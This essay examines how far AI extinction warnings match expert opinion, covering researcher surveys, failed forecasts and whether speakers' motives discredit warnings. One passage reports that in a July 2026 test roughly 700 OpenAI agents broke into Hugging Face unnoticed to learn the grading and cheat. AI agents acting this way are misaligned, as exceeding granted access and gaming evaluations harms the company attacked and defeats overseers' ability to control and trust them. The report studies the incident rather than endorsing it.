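Nobody can calculate the right probability from past cases, because there aren't any. Khlaaf told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. That is a fair objection to any precise number, including a reassuring one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero, and neither man can show by experiment that he's right. We can at least find out how far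 each warning departs from what other AI researchers think, though those researchers could all be wrong.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions | 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
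| University College London (UCL) | 3,718 | 4% | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | About 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

Katja Grace, the writer who connected unemployment with extinction, is the lead researcher at the research group AI Impacts. For each of the last two rounds of the survey, she and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly assigned each person either this version of the question, one about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, or one limited to the next 100 years.

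AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that across the three versions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. Because people tend to give round numbers, many answers may sit at 5% and many at 10%, and the median can then jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds.

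Researchers also disagree enormously. In 2023 their answers ran from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out. (That paper put the same question to 241 language models. Since the models learned from human writing, their answer of 10% is hardly a second opinion.)

Field's survey is much smaller. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, plus some doctoral students, a few LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship he had taken part in. The safety researchers made up only 9% of his respondents. Even if all of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, leaving them out would lower the share who agreed from 77% to about 75%.

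But people can agree with that statement without thinking a catastrophe is likely. An engineer can think that bridge designers should be concerned about collapse and still expect her own bridge to stand for a century. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed both that the risks deserve attention and that they are overstated.

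Field suggests that experts' scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field's abstract also understates how many experts knew the term. It says only 21% had heard of it, but in his figures 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

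### A probability and a worry

The UCL survey seems to contradict the others. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". She and her colleagues read thousands of open-ended answers from researchers in more than 90 countries and sorted them by topic. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk, at 3.4%, was not among the top ten.

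An American driver has roughly a 1% chance of eventually dying in a road accident. If asked what worries her most about her car, she may well mention the cost of repairs, but that wouldn't mean she thinks she can't be killed in it.

Someone who made the same mistake with the other UCL results would conclude that AI researchers think biased software is a myth, because only 4.5% of them mentioned bias. Only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.3% the environment. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, which Karanam counts separately from existential risk, though a loss of control is what most people who warn about extinction fear. Adding every answer about alignment, disempowerment, advanced AI or unspecified safety would bring the total to 12% at most.

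In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half of the same group put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or higher.

Still, the UCL result is a reason to be a little suspicious of those percentages. A researcher who really believed her children had a one-in-ten chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would probably think of that before misinformation. Some respondents who answered 10% may not have believed it the way they believe their house could burn down.

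The wording of the question can also change the answer. In a 2023 study, people who saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" put the chance of extinction almost a million times lower than others did. Grace replies in the *FAQ* on her survey's methodology that nobody else seems to have repeated this result. She also finds it hard to see why someone who meant 0.0001% would write 5% when they could write 0% or 1%. This is a good defense of the median estimate, but it doesn't show how firmly anyone holds the belief.

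### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine that could outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were carefully analysing the risk.

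Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, and he thought such vague ideas distracted people from urgent problems.

Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should cover it. Dietterich's point about assumptions also doesn't apply to the question behind the best-known figures, which is only about what future AI advances might cause. A sceptic who thinks nobody will ever build such a machine can answer 0%. Dietterich is right that the answers aren't risk analyses, and Grace largely agrees. She calls experts' forecasts inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that even rough guesses disprove the old claim that nobody working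 in AI was worried.

Van Erven's complaint about mechanisms is harder to dismiss. In 2023 the median estimate was 10% for a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI, and 5% for a disaster caused by AI in any way. The second outcome includes the first, so it can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but randomly chosen groups should have given more consistent answers if they had thought the matter through.

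Worried researchers may also be more likely to reply to surveys. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano imagined that researchers concerned about the danger were three times as likely to answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are concerned, and 30% of them reply compared with 10% of the rest. The survey would then receive 60 answers from concerned researchers and 80 from the others, so concerned researchers would seem to make up 43% of the field when they are really 20%.

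Grace has several reasons to think the bias was much smaller. The 2023 invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who had given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise an alarm.

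This doesn't rule out every kind of bias. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and she suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys like these may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

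Some critics distrust AI Impacts because part of its money comes from donors who worry about AI. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anybody, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. Her critics could say that donors don't need to influence her answers if they choose whom to fund. But UCL's survey isn't more reliable, because only 4% of the people invited replied. This comparison comes from Grace, who isn't a neutral judge of a rival survey.

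People who chose to attend talks about the danger gave very different answers. At a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. The median answer was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

### How the quoted warnings compare

Hubinger's estimate is higher than the typical researcher's. The AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and the general version has no deadline. Anyone who answered 10% must therefore have given 10% or less to everyone dying within ten years, which is the outcome Hubinger described. But many other researchers also see a high risk, since a quarter of them gave at least 25% to the broader outcome. Hinton's 10% has the same ten-year deadline, but he said in the same interview that nobody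 knows how to estimate the risk, so it would be unfair to accuse him of false certainty.

Soares is well outside the mainstream. To call extinction the most likely outcome, someone presumably has to put it above 50%. At most 26% of the 2024 respondents could have agreed, and the real share must be much smaller, because the 26% includes everyone who answered 25% or 30%. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superhuman AI built with present methods, but the title presents extinction as certain if such AI is built, and most experts have plenty of doubt about that. This doesn't prove the two men wrong, but they can't appeal to expert opinion and have to persuade readers by their arguments alone.

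Coxon's sentence about "the people building AI" could also mislead readers by suggesting that everyone in the field shares the fear. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Someone with that view is unlikely to think that AI will probably kill everybody before 2030, though Coxon wrote only that it "could".

He may have been right about the people he knew, since AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at frontier developers. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.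 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the odds at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

Expert opinion doesn't support claims of a consensus for slowing down either. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said faster development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said slower development would, and 29% chose the current pace. Many more, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety.

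Sceptics have also claimed that most experts agree with them. In his 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, Ng reported the view of another computer scientist, Chris Manning, that a "large, quiet majority" in AI did not share the safety crowd's views about existential risk. In a survey that AI Impacts carried out the same year, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This conflicts with Manning's claim if he meant that the majority expected the danger to be negligible.

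Forecasters outside the field have given much lower estimates. In a large 2022 tournament, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions gave a median estimate well below 1% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. If skill at predicting elections and prices carries over to an unprecedented danger, most of the AI researchers quoted here are exaggerating, but nobody knows whether it does.

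A warning can also seem to have more support than it has because "catastrophe" can mean harms of very different sizes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, if things continued as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of extinction.

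### Warnings and reassurances that proved wrong

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a huge scale. Newspapers called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The model was weak by today's standards, and critics still cite it when a company says its newest system is dangerous.

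OpenAI had described its nine-month delay in releasing GPT-2 as an experiment. Its warning was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about where the technology was going, since the misuse OpenAI feared became common once better models arrived. Someone who relied on the warning in 2019 would have lost little by waiting.

Other warnings have proved less accurate. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most, and 2024 passed without anything that clearly fits. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. This is a reason to distrust Hinton's timelines, and some of the 2026 warnings depend heavily on timing.

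Reassuring forecasts have done badly too. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 did not expect machines to outperform people at every task until 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved 19 years closer. The 2024 respondents also gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation, so neither date deserves much trust. In Field's survey, 35% of the experts agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", but people can only turn off an AI system if they know it is misbehaving.

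In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the researchers running the test did not notice, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a *Bloomberg* article. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was graded so that they could cheat.

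The attack is close to what safety researchers had predicted for years. Nobody asked the agents to attack a company, but doing so helped them with their task. This shows that AI systems can leave where their makers put them, but not that they want to hurt people or could kill billions. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered that a much smarter AI system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That may be so, but tricking a scientist into making a deadly virus is much harder than stealing the answers to a test.

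The more surprising the attack would be if AI were fairly safe, the more it should change someone's mind. Suppose a researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% before the attack, and thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. She should now put it at about 14%. If she instead agrees with LeCun that the attack was an engineering failure, which careless people could cause as easily in either world, she should stay at 5%.

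There is little evidence of how researchers have reacted. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, and "major risk" could mean many things.

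### Earlier predictions of doom

For about a century, people have predicted that technology would destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces the first popular version to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West feared that ever more powerful weapons would kill everyone. Later generations expected the end from nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The essayist remarks that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply. Ng made a similar argument in his 2023 letter, agreeing with Andreessen that new technologies set off predictable moral panics. He took examples from the website Pessimists Archive, such as the fears that lifts caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies.

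This record is a good reason to be wary of predictions based mainly on a general feeling that things are moving too fast. But we can learn very little about nuclear weapons from a fear about lifts, and the Palladium essayist concedes that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. People may also have prevented some disasters by taking the warnings seriously. For example, governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer began to recover.

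Predictions of extinction have a further peculiarity, which is that nobody survives to record a correct one. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each invent a weapon with a 10% chance of killing them all. On about 900 of them, people survive, and a columnist can write that the prophets of doom were wrong again. If the weapon were harmless, columnists on all 1,000 planets could write the same thing. A columnist who knows only that he is still alive can't tell which kind of weapon his planet has. (Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own survival is evidence at all in such cases.)

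The argument applies to fewer failed predictions than it may seem to. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Billions of people would have survived to confirm it, so when it didn't happen, he was wrong. The argument also doesn't make any particular warning more likely to be true, since someone with a baseless warning can also claim that his critics are alive only by luck.

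Near misses do leave evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. People who cite nuclear war as an apocalypse that never came should also count that night, when the world's safety depended partly on one man's guess about a faulty satellite.

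## Whether a speaker's motive counts against a warning

Most people who hear a warning about AI can't check it themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the people giving it, who have salaries, shares and reputations at stake. Critics often treat these interests as a reason to reject the warning. Logic textbooks call this a fallacy, but several philosophers who have studied it think it is sometimes reasonable.

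### Two fallacies

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of what the person claims. In the circumstantial version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, the critic alleges that the speaker's position rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. The encyclopedia's example is a study by industrialists that finds their factories pollute no more than the law allows. People may reject the study because it suits the industrialists, but the measurements could still be sound.

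The genetic fallacy is judging a claim solely by its origin. Indiana University's *Arguments X*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone who tells us not to believe the Wall Street Journal when it reports that lower taxes will boost growth, because the paper always says what Republicans want. The chapter uses "genetic fallacy" for institutions and other impersonal sources, and "ad hominem" for people. So "Amodei owns shares in Anthropic, therefore AI isn't dangerous" is a circumstantial ad hominem, while "The idea of killer AI comes from films, therefore it's nonsense" is a genetic fallacy. Accepting a claim only because it came from a famous laboratory would also be a genetic fallacy.

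People also ask why Anthropic keeps building AI if it is so dangerous. That is a fair question about Anthropic, but concluding from the company's behaviour that there is no danger is another kind of ad hominem, the tu quoque (Latin for "you too"). The encyclopedia compares it to ignoring a neighbour's advice to exercise because she never exercises herself.

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis mocked people who assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain how he came to hold his view. He named the habit Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. Such an explanation may be correct even when the opponent is right. For example, a psychologist could correctly trace a man's fear of burglars to his parents even if a burglar was breaking into his house.

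The textbook view is that all these attacks are irrelevant to whether a position is right. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* (2006), a conference paper, describes and rejects this view. Woods argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that such an attack raises doubt about whether the other side is arguing in good faith, and that drawing this conclusion provisionally is not a logical mistake. For example, a homeowner who distrusts a roofer's motives can sensibly ask for another opinion.

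### Arguments and testimony

Whether a motive matters depends on what the speaker is offering. *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) gives the example of a drug company's lobbyist who presents figures as proof that his company's drug A works better than drug B.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who got better | 98 | 63 |
| Patients who didn't | 49 | 21 |

More patients recovered on drug A, but more patients took it. Two-thirds of patients on drug A recovered (98 of 147), compared with three-quarters of those on drug B (63 of 84). We can show that the lobbyist is wrong without mentioning his employer, and his argument would be just as bad if someone with good motives had made it.

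That is an argument, which anyone with the time and skill can check. But we rely on testimony for the figures themselves, meaning that we accept them because somebody in a position to know has told us they are real. The lobbyist's honesty matters a great deal here, because checking the arithmetic won't reveal whether he invented the 98 patients.

Warnings about AI usually mix argument and testimony. Anyone who reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can judge its reasoning, and Soares's income from the book doesn't refute it. When Coxon says that models realise they are being tested, outsiders have to take his word for it or find someone else who has seen it happen. Estimates such as Hubinger's are almost entirely testimony, because he can't write down a calculation for others to repeat.

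Motives have some bearing on arguments too. A lobbyist can present true figures and leave out a trial that went badly. His interest is a reason to look for missing evidence rather than to dismiss his argument.

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote a book on ad hominem arguments, treated appeals to experts as reasonable but open to challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his scheme, a listener should ask whether the speaker is an expert in the subject and whether she made the claim in her professional capacity. If both are true, the listener may presume that the claim is true until something counts against it. Elsewhere Walton adds questions about whether the expert is honest and whether other experts agree. According to the encyclopedia, it is an error to rely on only some of the authorities when they are divided. AI experts are divided, so it is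 a mistake to quote only Hinton or only LeCun.

### How much a motive takes away

Suppose that before anyone speaks, the chance that AI is dangerous is 10%. A sincere expert warns the public 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and, because honest people make mistakes, 20% of the time if it is safe. A speaker who gains from warning the public does so 90% of the time either way. In 1,000 such cases, AI is dangerous in 100 and safe in 900.

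| Speaker | Warnings in 100 dangerous cases | Warnings in 900 safe cases | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere expert | 80 | 180 | 80 of 260, or 31% |
| Speaker who gains from warning | 90 | 810 | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Equally likely to be either | 85 | 495 | 85 of 580, or 15% |

The sincere expert is four times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, so her warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 31%. The other speaker's motive would lead him to give the same warning either way, so his warning leaves the estimate at 10%.

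The listener has no reason to lower her estimate below 10%. That would make sense only if the speaker were less likely to warn when there is danger than when there is none, and a wish to make money from fear is unlikely to have that effect. A critic who says "They only say it to sell shares, so AI is obviously safe" is treating the testimony as evidence of safety instead of just discounting it. The listener should go lower only if the speaker's earlier warnings had already raised her estimate, and then only to what it would have been without him.

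The result in the last row is 15%, rather than about 20% (halfway between 31% and 10%), because the warning is also evidence about the speaker. People who gain from warnings give them far more often, so after hearing one the listener should raise the chance that he is that kind of speaker from 50% to about 78%. If she then learns that he made a costly choice, such as giving up valuable shares, and becomes 90% sure that he is sincere, the chance of danger rises to about 29%.

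Real speakers are rarely so indifferent to the truth. An executive who profits from fear but doesn't want to look ridiculous might warn 90% of the time if there is danger and 60% if there isn't. His warning would slightly raise the chance of danger, from 10% to about 14%.

Agreement among speakers strengthens a warning only if they judge independently. If two sincere experts examined the evidence separately and both warned, the chance would rise to 64%. Two employees who read the same memos and hold the same shares may add little more than one would, so it matters whether people with different interests agree.

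Some researchers treat the classic fallacies in much the same way. The encyclopedia describes the work of Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who measure an argument's strength by how far it should change someone's belief, given what they believed before and how else the evidence could be explained. On their account, the same form of argument can be strong in one case and worthless in another. The method's obvious weakness is that the listener supplies the numbers. Someone who dislikes Amodei can decide that he would warn 90% of the time even if there were no danger, and the calculation will then give his warning little weight.

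### People who profit from reassurance

The same test applies to reassurance. If the sincere expert gives reassurance whenever she doesn't warn, her reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 3%. If someone who profits from calm says "it's safe" 90% of the time whether or not there is danger, his reassurance leaves the chance at 10%.

Cigarette makers are the standard example. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts that executives of several American cigarette companies met in December 1953 to discuss the scientific findings about smoking, and decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. Their interest in selling cigarettes was a good reason to ignore their reassurances, but it took studies of smokers to prove that smoking causes cancer.

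AlgorithmWatch contrasts these executives with the heads of AI companies, who talk about existential risk instead of calling for more research, as other industries do. But this describes only some heads of AI companies. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that the chief executives of big technology companies more typically promise that AI will transform the world, overwhelmingly for the better, and that its risks are manageable. These promises deserve as much skepticism as Amodei's warnings.

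An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more weight than an ordinary statement. Suppose a company that profits when the public is calm warns of a danger 30% of the time when the danger exists and only 3% of the time when it doesn't. Its warning would raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 53%, far more than the sincere expert's did, because the company has a strong reason to keep quiet.

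To use this rule, we have to know which statements are profitable. With AI that isn't clear, since alarming talk can help a company raise money but also put off consumers, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues.

### What happens when scientists' motives come under attack

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when someone attacks a scientist. The first experiment had 439 American college students and the second had 199 American adults from an online panel. Each person read 12 invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, mixed with others included to disguise the purpose of the study. Six of the 12 came with no criticism, and each of the other six came with a sentence containing a different kind of attack.

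In one claim, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his study had no control group. Others read that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years, that he had faked data, or that his degree came from a university with very low standards. Everyone rated their attitude to the truth of the claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how far each attack lowered the average rating, compared with ratings of the same claims without criticism.

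| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a specific flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

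Mentioning a conflict of interest did about as much damage as pointing out a flaw in the research, or even alleging fraud. Attacks on the scientist's competence had no clear effect. That is odd, because an honest but sloppy researcher's results still deserve distrust. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care more about a scientist's integrity and goodwill than about competence.

If people respond to AI researchers in the same way, saying that a researcher profits from fear will do more damage than saying she is bad at forecasting. It also doesn't require the critic to find a flaw in what she says.

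The four damaging attacks may differ somewhat in strength. The researchers used a strict threshold because they compared so many pairs, so they could have missed moderate differences. They also chose claims that nobody would have firm opinions about, whereas many people already have a view about AI and extinction. And they presented every attack as plain fact with no reply, which seldom happens in real disputes.

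The experiments also don't show whether the participants committed a fallacy. A conflict of interest should take away the support that Dr. Martinez's word gave to the claim. To find out whether people went further than that, the researchers would have needed to ask what people thought of the foot powder when no scientist had vouched for it. They didn't, so a drop of 0.6 or 0.8 could be sensible caution or an overreaction.

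### Newer experiments

People seem to notice motives much less when nobody points them out. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed 16 short news articles to 105 Australian students, 110 people online and 105 members of the general Australian public. In each article, a scientist made a claim and another person called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the critic was an expert in the subject and whether he had a vested interest, such as working for a maker of weight-loss pills.

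All three groups believed the original claim more when the critic lacked relevant expertise. The critic's vested interest affected the students' belief, but the other two groups largely ignored it. The study's design partly explains this, because the interest appeared only in the critic's job description and was sometimes just a commitment to a rival theory. Barnes and colleagues had devoted a whole sentence to the interest and attributed it to the person making the claim. Together, the studies suggest that an accusation of self-interest has most of its effect when someone states it explicitly.

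Suspicion can also make people think harder. Gierth and Bromme showed participants in Germany a fictional post about banning chocolate milk in school canteens, along with a table of results like the one about the two drugs. The post's conclusion about the table was always wrong. When the post's author was a lobbyist for a chocolate-milk company, participants interpreted the table better if he defended his product than if he argued against it. There was no such difference when the author was a university scientist or a spokesman for public health insurance.

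A speaker's motive is best used this way, as a reason to check the claim. But the post was always wrong, so doubting it could only help suspicious readers. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also have rejected a correct interpretation from a lobbyist.

Whether a personal stake seems suspicious also depends on the audience's own views. *When research is me-search* describes an experiment in which people learned that a researcher who studied veganism was a vegan. This made people who liked veganism trust the researcher more and made the others trust the researcher less. The effect was small, explaining a few per cent of the differences in people's ratings, but a programmer who fears AI may similarly seem a brave insider to some readers and a fanatic to others.

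### Tests with AI as the subject

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI and varied only the speaker's motive. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports a survey in which Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. Perceived bias was one of its five measures, but the strongest worry was about unintended consequences. Hoes and Gilardi varied the headlines their participants read, but not the speakers' interests. Field randomly assigned his experts to read one of three texts about the dangers of technology or an ordinary news article about AI, so both the author and the argument differed between texts.

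The Harvard event that produced such high estimates of the risk is even less informative, although it shows how people's views changed after they heard a well-known advocate. Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

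Their average estimate of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similar rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the largest changes among the least informed. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
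| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved because the arguments were new to them, or because they couldn't check the arguments and trusted the speaker. The survey can't separate these explanations. The experts had presumably heard the arguments before. There were ten experts, so the 20% who moved down were two people. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, and the hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known.

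The study had no control group, and its list of limitations omits this, though it includes self-selection and social pressure. Without a similar group who answered twice and heard something else in between, we can't tell how much of the change came from Soares's case and how much from seeing the question again or sitting in a worried crowd. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* treats people's increased confidence as a sign that they had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive bad argument would also make people more confident.

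Soares also co-wrote the study with Kestin, who moderated the event, so he has an interest in finding that his own talk had an effect. This is a good reason to want somebody else to repeat the study with a control group, but it doesn't change the count of 29 people who moved up and 6 who moved down. The missing control group would be just as serious a problem no matter who had run the survey.

A better experiment would give people a one-sentence warning about AI with no supporting argument. Some would learn that it came from a retired professor with nothing to sell, and others that it came from an executive with shares in an AI company. Other groups would read a reassurance from one of the same two speakers, and a control group would read nothing. If people who read the executive's warning were about as worried as the control group, they would have given it no weight. If they were less worried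 than the control group, they would be treating his financial interest as evidence that AI is safe.

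## How accusations of alarmism have played out in public debate

Nobody replied on Dr. Martinez's behalf in the foot-powder experiment, but in public disputes the accused usually reply, often with accusations of their own, and people may forget to ask whether the warning was right. Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 differed widely in how much people returned to that question.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

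In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin is the lawyer for Encode, which then had three full-time employees. Encode had campaigned for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and had opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a for-profit company. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin kept quiet until the governor had signed the law, because he wanted people to discuss the bill rather than a fight between Encode and OpenAI. On 10 October he accused OpenAI on X of trying to intimidate its critics and imply that Elon Musk was behind all of them.

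OpenAI gave a different explanation. Musk, who co-founded the company and now owns a rival, was suing it, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He wrote that subpoenas are routine when an outside group joins a lawsuit, that deputies often deliver them as a part-time job, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

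Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. He said OpenAI had trouble believing that its critics "just, like, actually care about this", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Kwon then published the list of documents OpenAI had requested, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Six of the nine requests name Musk, which supports Kwon's account. But one of those six covers everything Encode had about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not Musk was involved, and another request covers the name of every donor, with amounts and dates. Kwon said that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, which is plausible. Thezvi is scathing about most of the list but thinks it was fair to ask about donations from Musk. Still, a nonprofit with three employees has to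 pay someone to negotiate, and OpenAI was seeking private messages about a bill to regulate it.

Kwon's explanation fits the case of Tyler Johnston less well. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that says it had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI demanded his documents about its restructuring, which he said practically amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to. Kwon answered that the group was "suddenly newly formed" and had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston responds in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that the Midas Project was 19 months old, had taken no money from Musk, and had said that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked saintly in comparison.

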